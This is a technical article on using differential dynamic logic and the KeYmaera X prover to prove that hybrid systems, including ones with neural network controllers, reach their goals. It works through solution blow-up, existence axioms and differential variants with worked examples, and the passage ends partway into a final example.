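# Can Differential Dynamic Logic Prove That a Learned Controller Reaches Its Goal?

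## The question and the logic in which it is stated

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal logic for proving properties of systems in which a computer program and a physical process act on each other. In cruise control, for example, software picks an acceleration, and the car then moves according to differential equations until the software picks again. Engineers call such systems hybrid because the software changes variables in jumps while the physics changes them smoothly. Platzer (2024), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, surveys the main applications: obstacle avoidance for ground robots, a train control model of the US Federal Railroad Administration, and ACAS X, the Federal Aviation Administration's next collision avoidance system for aircraft. For ACAS X, a single page of dL was enough to cover half a trillion cases, and the analysis turned up 15 billion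 in which the property failed.

Those results are about safety, showing that the robot never hits the obstacle and the trains never touch. But the robot should also get to the charging station, and a proof that it does is a proof of liveness, or reachability. In recent years the controller has often been a trained neural network, and here too safety came first. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved for some aircraft encounters that a network avoids collisions over an unlimited time. Whether dL can also prove that a system controlled by a network reaches its goal is a harder question, because the motion has to last long enough, keep making progress, and enter the goal without first going out of bounds, all of which depends on the network's outputs along the way.

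### Plant, controller and closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control. Its state x changes according to a differential equation x' = f(x, u), where x' is the rate of change of x over time and u is the control input, such as a steering angle, a thrust, or a valve setting. The controller computes u from the state. Together, the plant and controller form the closed loop.

A plant with a single state variable is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

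x' = x² + u, starting somewhere in 0.1 < x ≤ 1, with the goal x ≤ 0.1.

With u = 0, this plant moves away from the goal, and it moves faster the farther away it is, so the controller has to push it back.

Suppose the controller is a feed-forward neural network. For all its internal complexity, such a network is a function g from the state to the control input. It passes its input through a sequence of layers, and each layer multiplies by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Two common choices for the nonlinear function are ReLU, which is max(0, z), and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The smallest interesting network for the plant above has one ReLU neuron, g(x) = −½ · max(0, x). For positive x this is simply −x/2, so the closed loop is

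x' = x² − x/2 = x(x − 1/2).

The sign of x − 1/2 determines whether the state rises or falls. From x = 0.4 the state falls and enters the goal at t ≈ 5.55. From x = 0.5 the push and the plant's own growth cancel, so the state never changes. From x = 1 the state grows, and the solution is x(t) = 1/(2 − e^(t/2)), whose denominator reaches zero at t = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. As t approaches that time, x goes to infinity, which is called blow-up, and the equation has no solution beyond it. No physical quantity becomes infinite, but the model cannot describe the system from that time on.

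A second loop on the same plant also fails, but less obviously. With u = −x² − x + 0.1, the equation becomes x' = −(x − 0.1). From every permitted start, the state keeps moving toward the goal without stopping or blowing up, but it never arrives, because the remaining distance shrinks like e^(−t). A start at x = 1 leaves a gap of about 0.00004 after ten time units. A proof has to distinguish getting this close from reaching the goal. Widening the goal to x ≤ 0.11 lets the same loop reach it from x = 1 at t ≈ 4.5.

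So far u has followed x at every instant. This continuous feedback puts the network's function g inside the differential equation, x' = x² + g(x). The usual requirement for the equation to have exactly one solution from each starting state is that g be locally Lipschitz continuous, meaning that near any given state, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) imposes this requirement on its controllers. ReLU and tanh networks both satisfy it.

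Digital controllers instead read the state, compute an output, and hold it constant until the next reading. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) models neural robot controllers this way, with a fixed control frequency. Between readings in such a sampled loop, the differential equation does not contain the network and is just x' = x² + u, where u is a constant.

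The two kinds of loop can behave quite differently, so a proof about one is not a proof about the other. If the one-neuron network reads x = 0.4 once and holds u = −0.2, the plant enters the goal at t ≈ 2.72, about half the time that continuous feedback takes, because the input stays strong while x falls. If the network reads x = 1 and holds u = −0.5, the blow-up comes sooner than under continuous feedback, at t ≈ 1.25, because the input no longer strengthens as x grows.

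### Hybrid programs

To state any of this in dL, one writes the system as a hybrid program. The language has few parts.

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | store the value of e in x |
| x := ∗ | store an arbitrary real number in x |
| ?Q | continue if Q is true; otherwise discard the run |
| x' = f(x) & Q | follow the differential equation for any duration, zero included, without leaving Q |
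| α; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α∗ | repeat α any number of times, zero included |

The formula Q after the ampersand is the domain constraint, the region that the solution must stay in while it evolves. Platzer (2016), in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, defines the meaning of a program α as the set of state pairs (ν, ω) such that some run of α leads from ν to ω. Most programs have many runs from the same starting state because they do not fix the outcomes of choices, the values of arbitrary assignments, the number of loop iterations or the duration of differential equations. This nondeterminism is deliberate, since a model has to cover behavior that nobody can predict exactly.

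The sampled loop for the running example is

( u := g(x); t := 0; { x' = x² + u, t' = 1 & t ≤ T } )∗

where t is a clock and the domain constraint t ≤ T forces a new reading after at most T time units. The same shape appears in work on real systems. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, uses it for the part of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, that steers a car along a planned path. There T is 0.03 seconds. Because the domain constraint sets only an upper limit, the model also covers readings that come early.

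A ReLU network fits into this language without any new symbols. The one-neuron controller is the program

(?x ≥ 0; u := −x/2) ∪ (?x < 0; u := 0)

in which the tests leave exactly one branch open in every state. The trouble is size. Each neuron adds a case distinction, and n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

### What the box and the diamond mean

dL makes statements about programs with two operators. The box formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from that state. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if at least one run of α ends in a state where P holds. Each is definable from the other: [α]P is equivalent to ¬⟨α⟩¬P, so that "P always holds" is the denial of "some run ends with P false". Safety properties usually take the form "start condition → [α]P" and liveness properties the form "start condition → ⟨α⟩P".

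For a differential equation, Tan and Platzer (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations*, spell the meaning out in terms of the solution itself. From a given starting state, x' = f(x) has one solution φ that extends as far into the future as any solution can. It exists for all times from 0 up to, but not including, some b. If the solution never blows up, b is infinite; for the loop x' = x(x − 1/2) started at 1, b is 2 ln 2. Then:

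- [x' = f(x) & Q] P is true if P holds at φ(τ) for every time τ < b up to which the solution has stayed in Q.
- ⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩ P is true if there is a time τ < b up to which the solution has stayed in Q and at which P holds.

The diamond version guarantees arrival. The differential equation has only one solution from a given start, so the only choice is when to stop, and that time must be finite. The formula ⟨x' = x(x − 1/2)⟩ x ≤ 0.1 is true from x = 0.4 but false from 0.5 and from 1. Adding the domain constraint x ≥ 0.2 makes it false from 0.4 too, because the state would have to leave that region before reaching the goal. For the quiet loop x' = −(x − 0.1), the corresponding formula is false from every permitted start.

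The box formula covers only times before b. Platzer compares it to partial correctness in ordinary program verification, where a proof guarantees that the result is right if the program stops, and leaves open whether it stops. For differential equations the consequence can be startling. Add a clock to the running example, start it at t = 0 and x = 1, and take the formula

[x' = x(x − 1/2), t' = 1] (t ≥ 2 → x ≤ 0.1).

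The formula can be read as a guarantee that the state is in the goal once two time units have passed. It is true, but only because the solution ceases to exist at t ≈ 1.39, so no run reaches t = 2 and the condition on x is never tested. Careless algebra also wrongly suggests arrival, since substituting t = 2 into the closed formula 1/(2 − e^(t/2)) gives −1.39, which lies inside the goal, although the actual solution had already diverged to +∞. Proving arrival with box formulas therefore requires a separate proof that the solution exists long enough, and dL has existence rules for that purpose.

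The diamond also has a weakness when a program contains real choices, because a true formula then means only that arrival is possible, not that a particular controller choosing within the permitted range will arrive. Ishii introduces dL with an example in which a particle starts at distance 1 from the origin and moves according to x' = ux + y, y' = −x + uy, while the controller repeatedly sets u to an arbitrary number that is zero or negative. The diamond formula for the whole loop, with the disk of radius 1/2 as its goal, is true because a controller that picks u = −1 sends the particle spiraling inward. But a controller that picks u = 0 every time is also permitted, and it leaves the particle circling at distance 1 forever. dL safety proofs usually rest on permissive controllers, called control envelopes. A neural network is a particular controller, so a diamond formula proved for a control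 envelope is difficult to transfer to the network.

### Invariants, Lie derivatives and the prover

A dL proof breaks a program into simpler parts. Platzer demonstrates this with a car at position x with speed v that must not pass the point m and can choose between two rates of deceleration. One axiom separates the choice from the motion that follows it. Another splits the choice into two cases, each with its own box formula. The proof then substitutes the chosen deceleration into the differential equation and replaces the equation with its solution, a quadratic in t. This leaves an inequality about real numbers, of the form "for all t ≥ 0, −(b/2)t² + vt + x ≤ m". Statements of this kind are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether they are true.

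Proofs of this sort use sequents. A sequent Γ ⊢ P means that the assumptions in the list Γ together imply the conclusion P. A proof rule has one or more sequents above a line and one below it, and proving all the upper ones proves the lower one. Working from the bottom up, the prover breaks the original claim into smaller claims until only arithmetic remains.

The step with the quadratic works because the car's equation has a simple solution. Most differential equations have no closed-form solution, so dL uses invariants. A formula I is an invariant of a differential equation if I → [x' = f(x) & Q] I is valid, that is, true in every state. This means that once I holds, it keeps holding for as long as the solution stays in Q. To prove that a formula is an invariant, it helps to know the Lie derivative of a quantity p, which is the rate at which p changes along solutions. For an equation in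 the variables x₁, …, xₙ, the Lie derivative is the sum of the terms (∂p/∂xᵢ) · fᵢ(x), which can be computed from the right-hand side of the equation without solving it.

For Ishii's particle, let p = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Its Lie derivative is 2x(ux + y) + 2y(−x + uy), which simplifies to 2u(x² + y²). Since u is never positive, p never grows, so the particle can never leave the disk of radius 1. Tan and Platzer state the general rule that p ≥ q is an invariant if the Lie derivative of p is at least that of q everywhere in the domain constraint.

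The quiet loop x' = −(x − 0.1) needs a trick. The claim is that x > 0.1 is an invariant, which would settle that the goal x ≤ 0.1 stays out of reach. But the Lie derivative of x − 0.1 is −(x − 0.1), a negative number whenever x > 0.1, so the rule just stated does not apply. The way out is to add a variable that the system does not have, a so-called differential ghost. Let y' = y/2, and choose its starting value so that (x − 0.1)y² = 1. The Lie derivative of the left-hand side is

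−(x − 0.1)y² + (x − 0.1) · 2y · (y/2) = 0,

so the product stays equal to 1 for all time, and a product with y² can only equal 1 if x − 0.1 is positive. The square of the ghost grows at exactly the rate at which the gap shrinks, like e^t against e^(−t). Adding it is harmless here because its equation is linear in y, which rules out the possibility that the ghost itself blows up and cuts the solution short. By the equivalence of [α]P and ¬⟨α⟩¬P, this box proof disproves arrival.

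Tan and Platzer also use box formulas to prove that a system reaches its goal, so every step of the proof depends on some invariant. Their main tool is a differential variant, a quantity that moves toward the goal at no less than a fixed rate.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X carries out these proofs. It is designed so that users need to trust only a small kernel, which Platzer puts at a few thousand lines of code. All other code, including the proof search and the shortcuts that users write, must go through the kernel to produce a theorem, so a mistake in that code cannot yield a false one. Researchers have checked the proof calculus with two other theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. To support arrival proofs, Tan and Platzer changed about 155 lines of trusted code and put the remaining 1,500 or so outside the kernel. KeYmaera X still relies on external software, Mathematica or Z3, for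 arithmetic, and an error in their decision procedures would carry over into the proof.

### Three degrees of knowledge about the network

The calculations above all used g(x) = −x/2. A trained network rarely has such a simple formula, and how much of the logic still applies depends on what information about the network is available to a prover.

In the best case, the proof can use the network's formula directly. KeYmaera X originally accepted only polynomials, which excluded tanh. In *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)*, Gallicchio, Tan and colleagues (2022) extended it to functions that solve differential equations, such as tanh, which solves z' = 1 − z² with value 0 at time 0. They then proved that a pair of interacting neurons, modeled by a differential equation with tanh terms, eventually enters a disk only slightly larger than radius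 2τ, where τ is a time constant of the model, and never leaves it. This result proves arrival with a neural formula in the equation, but the neurons form a small dynamical system of their own and do not control anything. For the arithmetic, the prover replaced each tanh with a fresh variable and kept only the fact that its square is less than 1, so this step used a bound on tanh instead of its full formula.

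This is close to the normal situation for networks of realistic size. The weights are stored in a file, so in principle g is known exactly, but Teuber and colleagues consider numerical reasoning at that scale far beyond what dL's proof calculus was meant for. A prover can still have bounds on g. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a program that takes a network and a box-shaped region of inputs and returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the program cuts the region into smaller boxes and tries again, processing tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls checking a network by itself open-loop verification, as opposed to verifying the network and plant together.

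The running example shows why splitting the interval matters. On the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, the one-neuron network's output lies between −0.2 and −0.05. From this bound alone, a prover can conclude at best that x' ≤ x² − 0.05, which allows x to grow at a rate of 0.11 at x = 0.4, even though x actually shrinks there. Splitting the interval into six pieces of width 0.05, with a separate output bound for each, is enough to prove that x' is negative on every piece.

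A dL proof can represent a network by an undefined function symbol g when only bounds on the network are known. A theorem containing g holds for every function that satisfies the stated assumptions. However, Platzer's 2016 semantics requires such functions to be smooth, or at least continuously differentiable, and a ReLU violates this requirement because it has a kink. A sampled loop can avoid the problem because the network's output enters the differential equation as a constant. The problem remains under continuous feedback, where the network itself is part of the equation.

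Sometimes the network's weights are unavailable, or the code around it is too complex to bound, and one can only observe the controller's outputs. Ishii works under this restriction with conventional software, the acceleration routine in Autoware. The routine mixes a standard control law with filtering and stored past values, so Ishii treats it as a black box, proves safety and liveness for a simplified model, and then checks whether recorded simulation runs meet the conditions under which the model's proof applies. In those runs the vehicle came within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 meters of its target position and 0.8 meters per second of its target speed. The check covers only the states that the simulated car passed through.

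## Ruling out blow-up: proving that solutions last long enough

The standard theory of differential equations guarantees a solution from each starting state but gives no answer to how long it lasts. In dL, the answer takes the form of a diamond formula about a clock. Add a variable t with t' = 1, which leaves the motion of x unchanged, and state

∀τ ⟨x' = f(x), t' = 1⟩ t > τ.

Tan and Platzer's global existence formula holds when the solution is global, meaning that for every number τ, it lasts until the clock has passed τ. If the clock starts at 0 and the solution blows up at time b, the formula fails for τ = b and every larger value. A proof can add a clock that starts at 0 to any system that lacks one.

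Engineers usually assume global existence, and with some reason. Machines do not vanish after half a second, and a controller that keeps a system close to a stable equilibrium also keeps its solutions from blowing up. The trouble is that everything proved afterwards then depends on a hypothesis that nobody has checked. Tan and Platzer found several published arguments that go wrong for this reason. One of them is a rule from 2010 for synthesizing switching controllers, which required only local Lipschitz continuity. Their counterexample is the system

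u' = u², v' = 1, with the goal v = 2.

The system starts at v = 0 and u = 1. The goal mentions only v, and v rises at a steady rate of 1, so under the old rule this counts as a proof that the system reaches the goal. But u = 1/(1 − t) blows up at t = 1, when v has only reached 1, short of the goal. With the equation v' = 1 alone, v would reach the goal. Adding u prevents this, even though u has no influence on v, because the solution of the whole system ends as soon as any variable goes to infinity.

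### Starting from a clock and adding the plant

The proofs begin with the clock alone, which runs forever. This is the axiom TEx (time existence), ∀τ ⟨t' = 1⟩ t > τ. The proofs then add the real system's variables one group at a time, and each addition needs an argument that the new variables do not blow up while the clock is still running.

This turns the differential ghosts of the previous section around. There, the proof added an invented variable to a real system. Here the clock is the original system, and the plant's own state variables are the ghosts. The axiom DG, for differential ghosts, is

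[x' = f(x) & Q] P ↔ ∃y [x' = f(x), y' = a(x)·y + b(x) & Q] P,

where y is new and P, Q, a and b do not mention it. The ghost's equation must be linear in y, although its coefficients may depend on x in any way.

Without this restriction, the axiom would let us add the ghost y' = y² to a clock, starting from t = 0 and y = 1. The combined solution exists only for t < 1, so the formula [t' = 1, y' = y²] t < 1 is true. The axiom would then yield [t' = 1] t < 1, which is false because the clock does reach 1. Linear equations cannot cause this, since their solutions grow at most exponentially as long as the coefficients stay finite.

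Most plants are not linear. Tan and Platzer therefore introduced a second axiom, BDG, for bounded differential ghosts, which permits any equation y' = g(x, y) as long as a separate proof supplies a bound on y. In the form that existence proofs use, it is

Suppose ‖y‖² ≤ p(x) holds along every solution of x' = f(x), y' = g(x, y) that stays in Q. Then if x' = f(x) can reach P while staying in Q, the system with y added can too: [x' = f(x), y' = g(x, y) & Q] ‖y‖² ≤ p(x) → (⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩ P → ⟨x' = f(x), y' = g(x, y) & Q⟩ P).

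Here ‖y‖² is the sum of the squares of the variables in y. If the smaller system can reach P and the bound holds, the larger system can reach P too.

The bound proves that the larger system's solution lasts as long as x's, even though it is a box formula, and a box formula can be true merely because the solution ends early. Suppose the larger system's solution ended at some time b, while x by itself would have continued past b. Then p(x) is continuous up to and including time b, so it has a largest value on that interval. The bound therefore keeps y within a ball of fixed size until b. But a solution can end in finite time only by leaving every bounded region, which contradicts the assumption. The argument also explains why p may not mention y. If it could, p = ‖y‖² would satisfy the condition for any equation.

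Often no bound on y is known in advance, while a limit on its rate of growth is easy to calculate. The Lie derivative of ‖y‖² is 2y·g(x, y), where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the results. The axiom DDG replaces the bound in BDG with the growth condition

2y·g(x, y) ≤ L(x)·‖y‖² + M(x),

which must hold along the solution for some terms L and M that do not mention y.

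DDG follows from the two axioms before it. Let a new variable z start at the value of ‖y‖² and follow z' = L(x)·z + M(x). This equation is linear in z, so DG allows it to be added. The gap z − ‖y‖² starts at zero, and its derivative is at least L(x) times the gap itself, so the gap cannot turn negative. Therefore z remains an upper bound on ‖y‖², which is the bound BDG requires. In effect, ‖y‖² may grow exponentially, but its growth rate may not scale like a higher power of ‖y‖². The equation x' = x² does not meet this condition from a positive start, since the derivative of x² is 2x³, which outgrows Lx² + M for any L and M that do not depend on x.

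### A particle with air resistance

The simplest example that needs an assumption about the initial state is v' = −v², where Tan and Platzer interpret v as the velocity of a particle slowed by air. The solution is v₀/(1 + v₀t), where v₀ is the initial velocity. The denominator never reaches zero for t ≥ 0 if v₀ is positive, but for v₀ = −2 it reaches zero at t = 1/2, and the velocity goes to −∞. The equation describes air resistance only while v is positive, because for negative v the term −v² accelerates the particle in the direction it is already moving.

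The claim to prove is

v > 0 → ∀τ ⟨v' = −v², t' = 1⟩ t > τ.

The proof treats v as a ghost of the clock and applies DDG with L = 0 and M = 0. This leaves TEx, which is an axiom, and the growth condition 2v·(−v²) ≤ 0, which holds whenever v is positive. To show that v > 0 is an invariant, the proof again uses an invented ghost, y, with y' = (v/2)·y. The product v·y² then has Lie derivative −v²y² + v²y² = 0, so v stays positive for the same reason that x − 0.1 did in the quiet loop.

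The proof uses the initial assumption only in this last step, and it never uses the formula v₀/(1 + v₀t). BDG would also work, because v² never increases and so stays bounded by its starting value.

### Adding variables in the right order

With several variables, the order of addition matters. Suppose that the variables fall into groups y₁, y₂, …, yₖ such that the equation for each group mentions only that group and earlier ones:

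y₁' = g₁(y₁), y₂' = g₂(y₁, y₂), …, yₖ' = gₖ(y₁, …, yₖ).

The rule DEx (dependency order existence) reduces global existence for the whole system to k box formulas, one for each group. For each group, the user chooses either a direct bound, as in BDG, or a growth condition, as in DDG. The bounds and the terms L and M may depend on the clock and all earlier groups.

Tan and Platzer illustrate the rule with u' = u, v' = uv. The growth here is violent. Starting from u = v = 1, v equals exp(eᵗ − 1), which is about 194 million after three time units and about 10⁶⁴ after five. It is nonetheless finite at every moment. The proof takes u first, with L = 2 and M = 0:

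2u·u ≤ 2·u².

For v it takes L = 2u and M = 0:

2v·(uv) ≤ 2u·v².

Both inequalities are equalities, so arithmetic proves them. The second is allowed because u comes before v in the order, so L may contain u. If the proof had added u and v as one group, L and M could depend only on the clock. No choice of L and M would then work, because when u = v the left-hand side, 2u² + 2uv², contains a cube, while the right-hand side contains only squares.

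For the most common equations there is no need to find L and M by hand. A function f is globally Lipschitz if a single constant C satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C‖x − y‖ for all x and y, however far apart. This is much stricter than the local condition that a neural controller has to meet. Linear equations satisfy it, and x² does not. The axiom GEx is the global existence formula for globally Lipschitz equations, with no further condition. To derive it, compare f(x) with f(0), which gives ‖f(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖ + ‖f(0)‖. Then

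2x·f(x) ≤ 2‖x‖·‖f(x)‖ ≤ 2C‖x‖² + 2‖x‖·‖f(0)‖ ≤ (2C + ‖f(0)‖)·‖x‖² + ‖f(0)‖,

where the last step uses 2‖x‖ ≤ 1 + ‖x‖². This is the growth condition of DDG with constant L and M. One technicality remains. The length ‖x‖ has a kink at zero, and dL excludes terms without a derivative, so the formal proof replaces the remaining lengths with squares at the cost of slightly larger constants.

GEx also covers systems in which each group's equation is affine in its own variables, meaning linear plus a term that does not contain them. The coefficients may depend on earlier groups. For example, the pair u' = u, v' = uv has this form, although it is not globally Lipschitz.

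The conference version of this work, *An Axiomatic Approach to Liveness for Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2019), took GEx and the bounded-region axiom BEx as basic axioms and justified them by mathematical argument outside the logic. Deriving both from BDG leaves fewer principles to trust and made the extension to ordered groups possible.

### Trapping the solution in a bounded region

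Many nonlinear systems blow up from some states and not from others, so no axiom about the equation alone can settle the matter. BEx, for bounded existence, handles them. Let B(x) be a formula that describes a bounded region. Then

∀τ ⟨x' = f(x), t' = 1⟩ (t > τ ∨ ¬B(x))

holds for every polynomial equation and every start. Either the solution outlasts τ, or at some point it is outside B. The derivation needs only one observation: a bounded region lies inside some ball, so the squared radius D of that ball can be the bound p in BDG. To turn this into global existence, one proves separately that the solution never leaves B.

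Take the running example x' = x² + u with a start in 0.1 < x ≤ 1, and suppose that the controller holds u constant at some value between −3 and −1.5. Let B be the interval −2 ≤ x ≤ 1, which contains every permitted start. At the upper end, x = 1, the rate of change is 1 + u, which is at most −0.5, so the state moves down into the interval. At the lower end, x = −2, the rate is 4 + u, which is at least 1, so the state moves up into it. A dL rule for barriers turns this into a proof. It establishes that p ≥ 0 is an invariant if p has a positive Lie derivative wherever p = 0, and here it applies once to p = 1 − x and once to p = x + 2. The interval therefore traps the solution, and BEx yields

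0.1 < x ≤ 1 ∧ −3 ≤ u ≤ −1.5 → ∀τ ⟨x' = x² + u, t' = 1⟩ t > τ.

The proof never uses the exact value of u, only its range, which will matter when the value comes from a network.

The upper limit on u matters because without it the state can blow up. The one-neuron network's outputs on the permitted starts are all above −1.5, and from x = 1 the state escapes through the upper end of the interval and blows up, as the previous section showed. The lower limit is less essential. With u = −5 the state would leave through the lower end, but it would settle near −2.24 and stay within the larger interval from −3 to 1.

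### Lasting until the goal is enough

Global existence is more than an arrival proof needs. Tan and Platzer make the point with a nonlinear spiral in the plane:

u' = −v − u(1/4 − u² − v²), v' = u − v(1/4 − u² − v²).

The squared distance from the center, w = u² + v², has Lie derivative 2w(w − 1/4). Solutions that start inside the circle w = 1/4 therefore spiral toward the center. They stay in the closed disk, so BEx proves that they last forever. Solutions that start outside the circle spiral outward ever faster and blow up.

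If the state starts on the circle w = 1 and the goal is w ≥ 2, solving the equation for w shows that the state reaches the goal at t = 2 ln(7/6) ≈ 0.31 and that the solution blows up at t = 2 ln(4/3) ≈ 0.58. The global existence formula is therefore false at every point of the starting circle. A method that required this formula could not prove that the state reaches the goal, even though it does so well before the blow-up.

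BEx can prove it because BEx allows the solution to leave the region. Let B be the ring 1 ≤ w ≤ 2 and let τ = 2/3. By BEx, the solution either lasts beyond time 2/3 or leaves the ring. Within the ring, w grows at a rate of at least 3/2, so a solution still inside after time 2/3 would have w > 2, which is impossible. The solution must therefore leave the ring, and because w is growing, it can leave only through the outer edge, where the goal begins. The next section develops the growth argument into a general rule.

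The proof uses a deadline of 2/3, which falls after the solution ceases to exist at 0.58. The proof still works because BEx guarantees only that either the clock reaches 2/3 or the state leaves the ring first. The user can therefore choose a deadline from a crude growth estimate without knowing when the blow-up occurs.

### What KeYmaera X works out by itself

Real models mix variables that cannot blow up on their own with variables that might. The axiom GBEx combines the two approaches for a system in dependency order. Groups whose equations are affine in their own variables need nothing further. The user supplies a bounded region for each of the other groups, and the conclusion is that the solution either lasts longer than τ or leaves one of these regions. In the counterexample u' = u², v' = 1, v needs no region, but u does. Starting from 1, u leaves every bounded region, so the gap in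 the 2010 rule becomes a proof obligation that the user cannot meet.

KeYmaera X finds the order automatically. It draws a graph with an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's equation mentions the first. Variables that depend on each other in a circle have to go into the same group, and sorting the groups along the arrows gives the dependency order. Tan and Platzer show the result for a system of eight variables:

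| Group | Equations | How the prover handles it |
|---|---|---|
| x₇, x₈ | x₇' = x₈, x₈' = −x₇ | affine, automatic |
| x₃ | x₃' = x₃² | nonlinear, but a single variable: decided by arithmetic |
| x₂, x₆ | x₂' = x₃ + x₆², x₆' = x₂² | nonlinear: asks the user for a bounded region or a growth limit |
| x₁, x₄, x₅ | x₁' = x₅, x₄' = x₁ + x₃² + x₆², x₅' = x₄ | affine, automatic |

The last group counts as affine despite the squares in x₄', because x₃ and x₆ belong to earlier groups. Only the pair x₂, x₆ needs human thought.

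A single variable that depends on no others is a special case because it either approaches a root of the right-hand side, where the motion stops, or goes to infinity. If the right-hand side is a nonlinear polynomial, going to infinity means blow-up. So the prover checks whether the state is at a root or has one ahead of it in its direction of motion. For x' = x⁴ − 5x² + 4, whose roots are −2, −1, 1 and 2, solutions that start at any x ≤ 2 last forever and all others blow up. For x₃' = x₃², solutions last forever exactly when they start at x₃ ≤ 0.

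For the running example with a constant negative u, the same test shows that the solution lasts forever if x ≤ √(−u) and blows up otherwise. When the one-neuron network reads x and holds u = −x/2, the condition becomes x ≤ 1/2. The loop with continuous feedback blows up above the same threshold.

This convenience can take more computing time. For the particle with air resistance, a proof by hand took 7 steps from the user and 2,040 steps in the prover's kernel, and ran in 1.8 seconds. The automatic proof took only 3 steps from the user, but 12,156 in the kernel and 3.7 seconds, because it ran the general one-variable test, while the manual proof used the physical insight that v stays positive. For u' = u, v' = uv, the automatic proof was better on every measure, with 2 user steps instead of 8 and a running time of 0.2 seconds.

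### Which existence claims have a proof

All the axioms for adding variables in these existence proofs rest on BDG. Tan and Platzer show that BDG is strong enough to prove the global existence formula if the global solution can be written as a term X(t) in the language of dL. The proof uses the fact that dL can prove every equation that holds along a solution, including x = X(t). The squared length of X(t) is then a bound on ‖x‖² that depends only on the clock, as BDG requires.

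The condition is demanding because terms in the basic language are polynomials, and even u' = u has an exponential solution. Extensions of the language add exponentials and so cover the solution of u' = u, v' = uv, which is an exponential of an exponential. The proof needs only a provable upper bound on the solution, which helps when the exact formula is unwieldy. Often no formula is needed. The DEx proof for the same system used only the terms 2 and 2u.

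For some systems, no such extension works. Polynomial differential equations can simulate any computer program, and some have solutions that never blow up but grow like the Ackermann function, faster than any tower of exponentials. More generally, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system of polynomial differential equations has global solutions.

If a goal has a deadline, solutions only need to last until then, and dL is better at proving this than at proving that they last forever. Platzer and Qian (2024) proved in *Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems* that if all solutions from a closed and bounded set of starting states last until a fixed time T, dL can always prove that they do, even if they blow up afterwards.

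## Ruling out stalling: proving progress at a minimum rate

A solution can exist forever without reaching the goal, as happens in the loop x' = −(x − 0.1). To rule this out, a proof must show that some measure of the distance to the goal reaches zero in finite time.

Programmers have long done this for loops. Suppose a loop subtracts 1 from a whole number n until n is 0. Every pass makes n smaller, and n cannot drop below 0, so the loop ends. Programmers call such a quantity a loop variant. The size of the steps does not matter, because whole numbers cannot keep decreasing without eventually going below 0. Real numbers can keep decreasing without ever reaching 0, as when a loop starts at x = 1 and halves x on every pass. With real numbers, the proof therefore needs a minimum step. If every pass lowers x by at least 0.01, x goes from 1 to 0 or below in at most 100 passes.

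A differential equation has no steps, so the minimum applies to the rate. In the quiet loop, the distance to the goal is x − 0.1, and it shrinks at a rate of x − 0.1. This rate is positive everywhere outside the goal but has no positive lower bound, because it approaches zero near the goal. If we widen the goal to x ≤ 0.11, the rate is at least 0.01 everywhere outside it. From x = 1 the state has 0.89 to cover, so it arrives within 89 time units. This proves arrival, although the bound is loose. The state actually arrives at about 4.5 because it covers most of the distance much faster than the minimum rate.

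A differential variant is a quantity p that generalizes this argument. One writes the goal as p ≥ 0 and shows that the Lie derivative ṗ is at least some constant ε > 0 while p is negative. The constant may depend on parameters that stay fixed during the motion, but not on variables that the equation changes. Symbolaris' *Differential Invariants for Differential Equations*, an overview of these methods, presents differential variants as the counterpart of differential invariants, since neither requires solving the equation.

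### Turning a time limit into a proof of arrival

The step from a minimum rate to a diamond formula rests on one axiom, which Tan and Platzer call K⟨&⟩:

[x' = f(x) & Q ∧ ¬P] ¬G → (⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩ G → ⟨x' = f(x) & Q⟩ P).

If G cannot happen while P is still false, and G does happen, then P must happen too. The axiom follows from the rules for box formulas. Suppose the solution never reached P. Then ¬P would hold throughout, so adding ¬P to the domain constraint would exclude none of the solution. The box formula would therefore cover the whole solution and imply that G never happens, contradicting the assumption that it does.

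For arrival proofs, P is the goal and G is the event that a clock passes some time B. If the clock cannot pass B while the goal is unreached, and the clock does pass B, then the system reaches the goal. The proof for a differential variant runs as follows:

1. Start a clock t at 0 and let p₀ be the initial value of p, which is negative if the system starts outside the goal.
2. While p is negative, it grows at a rate of at least ε. The expression p₀ + εt grows at exactly ε and starts at the same value, so p ≥ p₀ + εt.
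3. It follows that p₀ + εt is also negative during this period, which means that the clock has not yet passed B = −p₀/ε.
4. An existence proof shows that the clock does pass B.
5. K⟨&⟩ then gives p ≥ 0 at some finite time.

The proof rule derives ε > 0 ⊢ ⟨x' = f(x)⟩ p ≥ 0 from p < 0 ⊢ ṗ ≥ ε, provided that x' = f(x) has provable global solutions.

Every arrival proof of this kind combines a box formula about the motion before arrival with an existence proof that rules out a blow-up before time B. Earlier presentations often left the user to check outside the logic that the solution lasts long enough. Tan and Platzer turned this side condition into a formula that the prover has to establish. They also give a version of the rule that assumes only that the clock passes B, which is weaker than assuming global existence.

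The linear spiral is a simple test case:

u' = −v − u, v' = u − v.

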